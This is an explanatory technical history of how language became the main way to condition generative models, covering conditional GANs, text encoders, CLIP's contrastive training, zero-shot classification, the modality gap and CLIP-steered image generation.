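# Why language became the general way to condition generative models, from CLIP onward

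## Conditioning a generative model, and how it was done before 2021

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples to produce new examples of the same kind. A model trained on photographs produces new pictures, and other models produce text, video clips, 3D objects or the movements of a robot arm. Conditioning means giving the model an extra input that determines which kind of output it produces. Since 2021 that input has mostly been ordinary language, so a person types a description and the model produces something to match. Before then, users of image generators mostly chose from a short list of categories. Language processing moved from such lists to sentences before image generation did.

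A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, so a 64 by 64 pixel image is a list of 12,288 numbers. Almost all such lists look like static, and a tiny fraction look like birds, faces or rooms. A generative model represents a probability distribution over these lists, p(x), which puts most of its weight on lists that resemble the training data. Sampling from the model means drawing an image at random according to that distribution. Given a condition c, such as "a small red bird", the model represents p(x | c), the probability of image x given c, and sampling draws from the images that fit c. Two samples under this condition usually differ, because it doesn't specify the pose, the branch or the sky.

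### Choosing from a fixed list

For some years the usual image generator was the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of two neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that are set during training. The generator turns random noise z into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data rather than the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones, and adjusts the generator to raise the probability that the discriminator assigns to its images.

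A plain GAN gives its user nothing to ask with. As the tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) points out, each region of the noise does lead to outputs of some particular class, but the user cannot choose the class. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, supplied the missing choice by feeding a class label to both networks. Their data were handwritten digits, and the label was a "one-hot" vector: ten numbers, nine of them zero, with a single 1 in the slot for the wanted digit. With c for the label, the training objective is

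$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x \mid c)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid c)))]$$

Here D(x | c) is the discriminator's probability that x is real given the label, and G(z | c) is the image the generator makes from noise z under that label. The discriminator also receives the label, so it can reject even a realistic 3 generated under the label 7, because the training data contain no such pair. The generated digits matched their labels, but the conditional model scored worse than the unconditioned one on the likelihood estimate then in use (132 against 225), and Mirza and Osindero presented it as a proof of concept. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes a later variant by Odena and colleagues in which the discriminator has a second output that predicts the class, and training favours generated images that it classifies correctly.

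These methods limit a model to a fixed list of classes. A one-hot vector has one slot per class, and so does the output layer of a classifier. Adding a class means collecting pictures of it, paying people to label them, widening the layer and training again. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the image-and-caption model CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, where they wrote that this need for new labels limited the generality of the vision systems of the time. Labelling is also slow. COCO, a collection of annotated everyday photographs, took more than 20,000 hours of annotators' time, according to Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2015) in *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*.

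Researchers also tried replacing the single class with a vector of attributes, such as beak shape and wing colour, which can be combined in ways that classes cannot. But *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (Reed, Akata and colleagues, 2016) observes that attributes are cumbersome to obtain, because describing birds or flowers this way may require someone who knows the subject.

### Turning a sentence into numbers

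A model that conditions on a sentence needs it as numbers. The first step is to split the text into tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rare ones. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-2, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They built it from single bytes by merging sequences that often occur together, so any string can be split into tokens. Each token then gets an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and training tends to place tokens with similar uses close together. An encoder is a network that turns an input into embeddings. A text encoder does this for a prompt, the text a user writes to direct a model, and a generator takes these embeddings as its condition.

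Most text encoders are now transformers. Their main operation is self-attention, which *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes as replacing each element of a sequence with a weighted average of the rest. The weights depend on the elements, so in "a white bird with a red beak" the average for "red" can weight "beak" heavily and "bird" hardly at all. A small network then processes the result, and the model repeats both steps many times (96 in the largest language model of 2020). Averaging ignores order, so a transformer also needs a signal for position to distinguish "a white bird with a red beak" from "a red bird with a white beak".

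Diffusion models began to displace GANs for image generation around 2020. Researchers train a diffusion model by adding a known amount of random noise to a real image and adjusting the network until it can predict that noise from the noisy image. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and use the network to remove a little at a time until a picture is left. The network receives the condition as an extra input at each step.

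### Text in, text out

Language systems were also typically limited to tasks fixed in advance. A system for translation and a system for judging the mood of a film review typically had separate datasets and often separate architectures, and neither could do the other's work. McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, recast ten such tasks in a single format of question, context and answer, all in words. Translation, for example, was posed as the question "What is the translation from English to German?" A single network with no task-specific parts handled all ten tasks. It scored 13.7 on translation, compared with 25.5 for a copy of the network trained only on that task, but it scored 34.7 on extracting kinds of relation that were absent from training, compared with 15.6 for the copy trained only on relation extraction. The total scores were close, at about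 572 for the single network and 586 for the ten separate copies, out of a possible 1,000.

GPT-2 went further by doing without the task datasets. In the 2019 paper's notation, a system for one task estimates p(output | input), while a system for many tasks must estimate p(output | input, task). The task can itself be a string of words, such as "translate to french", so this is p(x | c) with an instruction as part of c. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token in about 8 million web documents, guessing that web pages contain many incidental demonstrations of tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English meaning in brackets. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 and matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the test's 127,000 training examples.

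Raffel and colleagues used the format for every task in their model T5. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", T5 returns "Das ist gut." Given two sentences and asked whether one follows from the other, it returns a word such as "entailment". Every task therefore uses the same output layer, which covers only the token vocabulary, so T5 can in principle answer a classification task with a word that is not one of the permitted labels. Raffel and colleagues still fine-tuned T5 on each task's own data.

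*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, could take on new tasks given purely as text, with no change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with several, which beat models trained specifically for the test under the same rules. It did poorly on some other tests, including one on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Still, by 2020 a person could give a language model a new task by describing it, while most vision systems needed a new set of labels.

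### Pictures and words before CLIP

Attempts to teach vision systems from words go back at least to 1999. According to the CLIP paper (Radford and colleagues), Mori and colleagues tried to improve image search that year by training a model to predict the nouns and adjectives in documents from the images beside them. *Object Recognition as Machine Translation* (Duygulu, Barnard and colleagues, 2002) treated image regions as one language and keywords as another, and learned a dictionary between them from 4,500 annotated pictures. Only 80 of the 371 words in its vocabulary were ever the system's best guess for a region, and it could not tell a train from a locomotive.

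Joulin and colleagues had far more data, about 99 million photographs from the sharing site Flickr with whatever text their owners had typed, such as a caption beginning "article in the local paper about all the unusual things". They removed the 500 most common words and trained a network to predict which of up to 100,000 remaining words went with each photo. Its visual features worked about as well on other tasks as features learned from ImageNet, the standard collection of some 1.28 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes. So messy text could replace careful labels for training. But the network was still limited to a fixed list of words, though a longer one, and it ignored word order.

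In *Learning Visual N-Grams from Web Data* (2016), Li, Jabri and colleagues replaced single words with 142,806 phrases of up to five words, so that their model could tell "city park" from "Park City". They then tested the model zero-shot, meaning without training examples for the task. They looked up the ImageNet class names in the phrase list and gave each picture the name that scored highest. This method was 11.5% accurate, while classifiers of the time trained on ImageNet's own labels were several times more accurate.

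That figure has become a standard measure of how weak the approach was before CLIP, but much of the failure came from missing vocabulary. Only 326 of the 1,000 class names were in the phrase list, and accuracy on those classes was 35.2%. That alone gives almost exactly 11.5% accuracy across all 1,000 classes, so the model seems to have got next to nothing right on the rest. However, Li and colleagues started their image network from weights already trained on ImageNet, so the result depended partly on the hand-made labels that the method was meant to do without.

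Reed and colleagues built a GAN that generated pictures from captions, where earlier conditional GANs had used class labels. They first trained a text encoder to match captions with images. The encoder turned each caption into 1,024 numbers, which the generator compressed to 128, joined to 100 random numbers, and expanded into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels.

A discriminator trained only on real pictures with their correct captions and generated pictures with captions can succeed by judging realism alone, which puts little pressure on the generator to match the caption. Reed and colleagues therefore added a third kind of pair, real pictures with the wrong caption, and trained the discriminator to reject those too. They also trained the generator on points halfway between the embeddings of two captions, which required no extra captions or labelling. For birds, adding these points produced plausible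 pictures rather than ones that only had the right colours.

Reed and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of birds and 8,189 of flowers, each with five captions, and kept 50 bird species and 20 kinds of flower out of training. The model could still generate images of these from descriptions. A one-hot label has no slot for an unseen species, but "pink breast" and "black wings" use words that appeared in the training captions of other birds. The evidence comes mostly from looking at samples and covers two narrow subjects. When the same design was trained on COCO, which includes street scenes and ball games, the results looked encouraging from a distance but were incoherent up close, with "human-like blobs" on the baseball field.

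### Three jobs, and four candidate reasons

These systems use language in different ways. Joulin and Li use it as a training signal that describes the content of the training data, and the finished network takes only images as input. The instruction typed to GPT-3 is a control channel, the input through which a user or another program directs a trained model. Reed's captions serve as both. Language can also be a readable record, text that people inspect to learn what instructions a model received or what it is doing. Anyone can read "this small bird has a pink breast" in a log, but a one-hot vector can't be interpreted without a list of what each position stands for. The record can still be incomplete. In Reed's generator, the noise determines the bird's pose and background, which the caption typically doesn't mention.

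A model can learn a great deal from captions and still respond to only half the words in a prompt, so success in one of these jobs does not settle the others. Why language, and not sketches, sliders or ever longer lists, became the usual way to direct generative models has at least four candidate explanations:

1. Captions are plentiful on the web. People have already attached text to enormous numbers of pictures for purposes of their own, so a developer can collect training data without paying annotators.
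2. Words combine into unlimited conditions. Ten colours and the names of five parts of a bird are fifteen words, and they describe 100,000 differently coloured birds. A list of classes would need an entry for each.
3. Developers can reuse pretrained text models. T5 learned from about 750 gigabytes of English web text, and Raffel and colleagues released the trained model, so the builder of an image generator can start with an encoder that already captures much about how words relate.
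4. People and other programs can already write it. A user has no new notation to learn, and the output of a language model can go straight into an image generator as its prompt.

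## CLIP: learning images from captions, 2021

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Training places the embeddings of a picture and its caption close together in a joint embedding space. Given a picture and some candidate texts, CLIP scores how well each text fits, but it cannot generate anything. But it learned from whole captions, where Joulin and Li had used lists of words and phrases, and a user can direct it by typing.

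### Collecting the captions

The public collections of captioned photos were either small or poorly captioned. COCO had about 100,000 training photos. The Flickr collection that Joulin used had about 100 million, but many of their titles were automatically generated filenames such as 20160716_113957.JPG. When Radford and colleagues kept only the photos with a title or description in English, 15 million remained.

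OpenAI gathered its own 400 million image-text pairs from the public web by looking for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search queries. The queries came from four sources: every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, word pairs that occur together unusually often, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and the entries of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Each query could contribute at most 20,000 pairs, which kept common subjects from crowding out rare ones. Nobody labelled the images for this purpose, but the choice of queries determined which images were included.

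### One training step

The image encoder is either a ResNet, a standard type of image network, or a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them much as a text transformer processes tokens. The text encoder is a transformer that has 63 million weights in its basic version and accepts at most 76 tokens. Its output at the end-of-text marker represents the whole text. Both encoders start from random weights, so reusing a pretrained text model, one possible reason for language's success, played no part in CLIP itself.

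A final layer in each encoder converts its output to a vector, and the vectors from both encoders have the same number of entries. CLIP then normalises each vector by dividing it by its length. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying two normalised vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

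A batch of N pairs produces an N by N table of similarities, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and N² − N false ones everywhere else. Writing s_ij for the similarity of image i and text j, the loss that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image i, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption i. Minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer is called the cross-entropy. The loss is symmetric because it averages the two directions. The temperature τ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities.

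Here is an invented batch of three pairs, with τ = 0.01:

| | "a red bird" | "a city park" | "a bowl of pasta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the bird | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Photo of the park | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Photo of the pasta | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Dividing the first row by 0.01 gives 30, 28 and 27. Only the differences matter, so the bird photo's own caption gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻² + e⁻³) = 0.844, and −ln 0.844 is 0.170. The park photo is slightly closer to the bird's caption than to its own, so it does much worse. The same sums for every row and column give:

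| Pair | Right caption, given the photo | Loss | Right photo, given the caption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.844 | 0.170 | 0.727 | 0.318 |
| Park | 0.259 | 1.349 | 0.468 | 0.759 |
| Pasta | 0.976 | 0.025 | 0.936 | 0.066 |

The average loss is 0.515 for finding captions and 0.381 for finding photos, so the loss for the batch is 0.448. Guessing at random would give ln 3, or about 1.10.

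The training algorithm adjusts both encoders to lower this number. Each step pushes a photo away from a wrong caption in proportion to the probability the model gave that caption. The park photo gave the bird caption 0.705 and the pasta caption 0.035, so the push away from the bird caption is about twenty times as strong. Most of the learning therefore comes from wrong captions that the model rates as likely. With τ = 1, the same table would give a loss of 1.08, hardly better than guessing, because similarities that differ by a few hundredths would give almost equal probabilities. Radford and colleagues trained the temperature along with the other weights. It started at 0.07 and fell to 0.01, the lowest value they allowed.

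The real batches held 32,768 pairs, so each table had over a billion entries. Training ran through the data 32 times, which would take 405 years at one image per second. The largest vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors.

### Why CLIP does not write captions

OpenAI first trained a model to predict each caption word by word from the image. Its text transformer already used twice as much computation as its image network, and the model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a much simpler one. The simpler model predicted only which words a caption contained, ignoring their order, which is called a bag of words. Keeping the bag of words but training the model to match images with captions, instead of predicting the words, made learning another four times faster. Together, the two changes made it about twelve times faster.

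Predicting a caption's exact words is probably harder than matching because people write all sorts of things next to their pictures. A photo of a dog on a beach might come with "Rex at his happiest" or "Cornwall, day three", and a model can't predict those words from the image. In the matching task, the model only has to pick the right caption out of the batch, and it can often do so when the caption merely hints at a dog or a beach.

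Radford and colleagues chose CLIP's contrastive training method for how fast it learned to name ImageNet classes. Naming an object takes only a noun or two, so this test did not reward learning grammar. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) points out that a bag of words can be enough for contrastive training, which helps to explain CLIP's weakness with word order. The method also limits CLIP to choosing among the texts it receives, whereas a captioning model can produce new descriptions.

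### Building a classifier out of words

Suppose someone wants to sort pet photographs into 37 breeds. A conventional classifier ends in a table of weights with one row per breed. It multiplies the image's embedding by each row and picks the breed with the highest result, and it needs labelled photographs to learn the rows. With CLIP the user types the 37 names, the text encoder turns each name into an embedding, and those 37 embeddings serve as the rows. For an image embedding x and text embeddings w₁ to w_K, the probability of class k is

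$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{x \cdot w_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{x \cdot w_j/\tau}}$$

To classify an image, CLIP makes the same comparison as in the image-to-text half of its training loss, with class names in place of the batch's captions. In effect, each training batch is a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

With CLIP, language becomes a way to control the model as well as train it. The text encoder is still used after training, so users can choose the classes CLIP sorts images into by typing their names, and add a class by typing another name. Joulin's network also learned from captions but had no text input, so training on captions does not by itself let users control a model with language.

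Rewording the class names can improve CLIP's accuracy without changing the trained model's weights. ImageNet has separate classes for the crane that is a machine and the crane that is a bird, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Single words are also unlike most of the training captions, which were usually sentences. Putting each name into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text embeddings from 80 templates added another 3.5. Adding "a type of pet" helped with pet images, presumably because "boxer" can also mean an athlete.

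### What the typed names could and could not do

The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly without using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples. This matched the original ResNet-50, which had used all of them. Li's phrase model had reached only 11.5%, but the gap is not due to the method alone, because CLIP also had ten times the data, nearly 100 times the computation per prediction and probably over 1,000 times the computation in training. When Radford and colleagues trained a small CLIP on Li's data, it reached the same 11.5% within a day on a single graphics processor, even though, unlike Li's network, it did not start from ImageNet weights.

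On average, giving CLIP only the name of each class worked about as well as training a classifier on its image embeddings with four labelled examples per class. The number of examples needed to match the name ranged from less than one to 184 per class, depending on the dataset. A name can be more useful than an example because an example is ambiguous. One labelled photo of a dog on a beach leaves open whether the class is dogs, beaches or sunny weather.

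CLIP's image embeddings held more information than zero-shot classification by class name could use. On most datasets, classifiers trained on those embeddings with full sets of labels scored 10 to 25 points higher than the zero-shot version.

CLIP also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. On seven collections that depict ImageNet's classes in other ways, including sketches and artistic renditions, an ordinary ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on these collections by up to 75%. Training a classifier on top of CLIP with ImageNet's labels raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the other seven.

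*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traced this robustness mainly to which images the model trained on. Its experiments ruled out the size of the training set, the use of language and the contrastive loss as the main cause. Language still helped indirectly, by making a varied training set easy to assemble. That fits the explanation that captions mattered because they were plentiful.

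Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP did poorly on satellite images, on tumours in lymph nodes and on counting objects. On some unusual tasks, such as judging the distance to the nearest car, its accuracy could be close to chance. It read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, less than a simple statistical model working on the raw pixels, and a search of the training data found almost no similar images. Training on varied data had hidden the problem of generalising to new kinds of input without solving it. They also acknowledged that they had repeatedly checked CLIP against thousands of labelled examples while developing it, which would not be possible in a truly zero-shot setting.

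CLIP sorts images into whatever categories the user supplies, including inappropriate ones, because it has no way to reject the list. When the team added crime-related and non-human categories to a test on photographs of faces, CLIP put 14.4% of the Black faces in a non-human category, compared with 5.5% of the white faces and none of the East Asian ones.

### The gap in the joint space

A photo of a bird and the words "a photo of a bird" ought to land in about the same place in a joint embedding space. They don't. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 COCO photos and their captions with CLIP and found the images in one region and the texts in another. They measured this modality gap as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

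$$\left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \right\| = 0.82$$

All the embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, where opposite points are 2 apart, so 0.82 is a large distance.

Classification can still work well across such a gap. Subtracting 0.1 from all nine similarities in the bird, park and pasta example leaves every probability unchanged. CLIP only compares a photo with texts, or a text with photos, so it doesn't matter if all the texts are equally far from the photos.

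The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings comes partly from the starting weights. Liang and colleagues found that a network with random weights gives nearly all inputs embeddings that point in the same direction. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between two images' embeddings was 0.99. Two networks with different random weights point in different directions, so the gap exists before training begins. Training then preserves it. When the team moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss rose at CLIP's temperature of 0.01, but not at higher temperatures. They also trained a model that started with almost no gap (0.04) and ended with one of 0.75.

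Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, showed that the contrastive loss alone can produce a modality gap. They gave two networks identical starting weights and trained both on images of handwritten digits, with no text. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings overlapped at the start but separated as soon as training began. The researchers attribute the separation to the part of the loss that pushes false pairs apart, since two networks with separate weights can partly satisfy it by moving all of one network's embeddings away from the other's. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and captions that leave out much of what a picture contains. These may add to the gap.

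Closing the gap does not reliably make CLIP better, and how it is closed seems to matter more than its final size. Liang and colleagues improved accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5% by narrowing the gap, but got small gains on other tasks by widening it. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) finds that the gap mostly shrinks as either encoder grows, while zero-shot performance does not follow the same pattern. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) studies this mismatch across several datasets and correction methods. However, Mager and colleagues narrowed the gap and improved zero-shot accuracy on all their benchmarks by changing the loss so that it also compares images with images and texts with texts.

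The gap is a practical problem for an image generator that has learned to turn CLIP's image embeddings back into pictures. Text embeddings share the same space, but they lie in a region where the generator has had no training. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) tried feeding them to the generator anyway in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper on OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The pictures were reasonable but scored 16.55 on FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones (lower is better). Adding a network that first converts the caption into a plausible image embedding brought the score down to 7.99. A generator trained on text embeddings from the start scored 9.16. This last generator got most of the improvement and never had to switch from image embeddings to text embeddings, so most of the poor score was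 probably due to that mismatch, and less to the detail that captions omit.

### Could CLIP have done without language?

Although CLIP learned from captions, the evidence suggests, with some qualifications, that a model can learn good visual features without language. It does not show that a user can retrieve those features with words unless someone links them to text.

For years, CLIP and image-only models were hard to compare because the CLIP models usually trained on far more data. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, April 2025) removed this difference by training both kinds on the same 2 billion web images. The CLIP models also received the captions. The image-only models used DINOv2, a method that trains a network to give matching embeddings to different altered versions of one picture. Each kind came in five sizes, from 1 to 7 billion weights.

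To test them, the team attached each image network to the same language model, Llama-3 8B, and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. A language model that also takes images as input is called a vision-language model. The image networks' own weights stayed fixed throughout. Average scores on 16 question-answering benchmarks were:

| Weights in the image network | Image-only | CLIP |
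|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 |

The final lead of 0.9 points is small. The trend is better evidence, because the image-only models improved at every size while CLIP levelled off at 3 billion weights. When trained on 8 billion images instead of 2 billion, the largest image-only model reached 55.2.

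Captions seemed to help most clearly with reading text and charts, where CLIP still led image-only training by about 35 to 31 at 7 billion weights and 2 billion images. But this lead also depended on which images were used for training. When Fan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-weight image-only model on just the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, its score on these tasks rose from 26.8 to 40.4. The CLIP model of that size, trained with captions on all the images, scored 36.1.

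The image-only models were not entirely "language-free", because captions helped select their training images. The images came from a collection called MetaCLIP, whose makers chose them by matching captions against a list of queries, as Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues explain in *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024). Many of the images also contained writing. Diversity clearly mattered too, because image-only models trained on ImageNet alone scored about 46 and did not improve with size.

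A smaller experiment from October 2025 suggests that captions matter more. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, an earlier image-only method, with the same architecture on the same 10 million images for 20 passes. They tested the image networks by fitting simple classifiers to their embeddings and by building each network into LLaVA, a vision-language model.

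| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Classifying models of car | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Classifying species of bird | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Classifying kinds of flower | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| General questions about pictures | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| Questions about documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| Questions that require reading text in pictures | 47.5 | 40.0 |

Captions seem to help where people tend to write down the distinction. For example, someone who posts a photo of a car often names the model. Liu and colleagues conclude more broadly that language helps with fine distinctions, but the flowers are a counterexample. When a pretrained language model replaced CLIP's text encoder, the average score in LLaVA went from 41.4 to 40.5, so at this scale a text encoder with better language ability did not improve the image encoder.

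These results are compatible with Fan's. Captions help a small network trained on 10 million images learn differences that aren't prominent in the pictures alone, but most of that advantage disappears with billions of images and a large network.

### Features that words cannot reach

An image-only network may well produce different embeddings for herons and storks, but nothing connects either embedding to the word "heron". Typing the word has no effect because the network has no text encoder. Fan and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their models, which cannot do zero-shot classification as they stand. They got their benchmark scores only after training a language model to use the embeddings.

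An image network can also be linked to language after it has been trained. *LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) locked the weights of a trained image network and used CLIP's loss to train only a text encoder to match it. In a test on 4 billion image-text pairs, this reached 70.1% on ImageNet, compared with 57.2% when the image network was also retrained on the captions and 50.6% when training started from scratch. These results suggest that captions are good for learning which words go with which visual features, but less good for learning the features themselves. The best image network in *LiT* had learned from labelled pictures, but the method also beat training from scratch when the locked network had learned from images alone.

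Jose and colleagues did the same with DINOv2. Their linked model reached 81.4% on ImageNet after 19 hours of training on 128 graphics processors, not counting the earlier training of DINOv2 itself. A CLIP trained on the same data took 110 hours to reach 79.0%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 82.3% for a later version of the linked model. These linked models all beat the original CLIP's 76.2%, using visual features learned from images alone.

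The linking still takes many captions. Jose's best models processed about 3 billion image-text pairs, although an early trial on about 12 million public pairs reached 70.0%. For comparison, Zhai and colleagues report 31.3% for a CLIP trained from scratch on public data.

Locking the image network weakens the model's handling of text. CLIP's text encoder did 4.2% better on average than Jose's on language-only tests. Jose's model found the right COCO photo for a caption 45.4% of the time, against 51.1% for SigLIP, a variant of CLIP in which both encoders learn together. Jose and colleagues attribute this to the frozen image network, which lets the text embeddings move towards the image embeddings but leaves the image embeddings little room to move towards the text.

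## From scoring images to training generators on text, 2021–2022

CLIP cannot produce images, but during 2021 hobbyists and academic groups used its scores to steer existing image generators towards a prompt. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Google and a group at two German universities used captioned images to train new generators that took the prompt directly as input. By the end of 2022, these had largely replaced generators steered by CLIP.

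### Steering a generator with CLIP

OpenAI released CLIP's weights on 5 January 2021. Within a day, people were using CLIP to steer image generators, according to Snell's *Alien Dreams* (2021), a blog history of the art scene that followed. A couple of weeks later, Ryan Murdock released The Big Sleep, which joined CLIP to BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. By April, Murdock and Katherine Crowson were both using a newer generator, VQGAN. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) later described the method in full.

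None of these generators had a text input. VQGAN compresses a picture into a grid of embeddings, z, and has a decoder that turns such a grid back into a picture. Steering it means searching for a grid whose picture suits the prompt:

1. Encode an image of random pixels to get a starting grid z.
2. Decode z into a picture.
3. Make many altered copies of the picture by cropping, flipping, recolouring and adding noise. Embed each copy with CLIP, and average the distances between these embeddings and the prompt's embedding.
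4. Calculate how that average would change if each number in z rose slightly. This list of rates of change is the gradient.
5. Move every number in z a little in the direction that reduces the distance, and return to step 2.

Leaving out the altered copies, each round makes the change

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta \, \nabla_z \, D\big(f(G(z)),\, g(c)\big)$$

Here G(z) is the decoded picture, c is the prompt, f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders, D is the distance between two embeddings, ∇ is the gradient and η is the step size. Crowson and colleagues ran 400 rounds per picture. They also penalised large values in z, which removed patches of unwanted texture.

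The software finds the gradient by working backwards through CLIP and then the generator, as in neural network training, but uses it to change z instead of the weights. Users could therefore steer a generator without training anything, and could swap in a new one soon after its release. They could also edit a photograph by starting from it instead of from random pixels.

The wording of a prompt mattered, as it had when people used CLIP to classify pictures. Users found that adding "rendered in unreal engine", the name of a video game engine, made pictures look much more realistic. *Alien Dreams* suggests that CLIP's training data included many game images with such captions. Although prompts were easy to type, it was hard to know which words would work, and users took several months to find this phrase. The method still became popular, and by 2022 Crowson and colleagues reported more than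 10 million uses across commercial websites.

Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, applied CLIP to editing. Their generator was StyleGAN, a GAN that produces very realistic pictures of one kind of subject, such as faces, from a list of numbers w. Given a photo with numbers w_s and a prompt t such as "a person with purple hair", their simplest method searches for the w that minimises

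$$D_{\text{CLIP}}(G(w), t) + \lambda_{\text{L2}} \lVert w - w_s \rVert_2 + \lambda_{\text{ID}} \, L_{\text{ID}}(w)$$

The first term is the distance between the picture and the prompt in CLIP's space. The second keeps w near its starting point, and the third uses a face recognition network to keep the person recognisable. The two λ weights set the strength of the second and third terms. When prompting for a different person's face, the user lowers the weight on identity.

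This search took 98 seconds per edit. To speed it up, Patashnik and colleagues trained a small network for each prompt, which took 10 to 12 hours but then edited any face in 75 milliseconds. Each network changed different faces in similar ways, with average cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.84, so the researchers also built a method that turns a prompt into a single direction of change for all pictures. This method needs about four hours of preparation for each generator, after which any new prompt takes 72 milliseconds.

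That last method takes the change in CLIP's embedding from a neutral text to the requested one, and looks for changes to StyleGAN's settings that move the image embedding in the same direction. This should largely avoid the modality gap, because if every text embedding is offset from the image embeddings by about the same amount, subtracting one text embedding from another cancels the offset.

### Slow searches and misleading scores

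Steering a generator with CLIP was slow because every picture needed its own search. Each round ran the generator, embedded many altered copies of its output with CLIP, and backpropagated through both networks. Crowson and colleagues measured 188 seconds per picture for VQGAN-CLIP on a V100 graphics processor. A small version of OpenAI's GLIDE, a generator trained on captions, took about 10 seconds.

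GLIDE generated pictures quickly, but only after a long training run. Crowson and colleagues estimate that training the small version took the equivalent of 19,200 hours on one V100, so it would have to produce about 384,000 pictures before it saved any computation overall. Training made sense for a company that expected many users, while steering suited hobbyists, who could run it on free hardware.

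A picture could also score well and still look wrong. CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, and this training did little to constrain its scores for the vast number of pixel patterns that no one would post. A search that follows the gradient can drift into those patterns because it accepts any change that raises the score. High-scoring pictures that look wrong are adversarial examples, inputs that get a high score from a network without having the property the score should measure.

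The altered copies in step 3 should make CLIP somewhat harder to fool, although Crowson and colleagues added them because the gradient from a single copy was too noisy. Cropping and flipping a picture of a bird leaves the bird recognizable, but may disrupt a pattern that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels. The generator also helps because it has learned to produce pictures rather than static.

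CLIP's scores could be wrong even for ordinary photographs. In the DALL-E 2 paper, Ramesh and colleagues show an apple with the word "iPod" on it. CLIP gave a probability of 99.98% for "iPod" and 0.02% for the correct variety of apple. A system that maximises such a score could therefore score well by writing an object's name in the picture instead of drawing the object.

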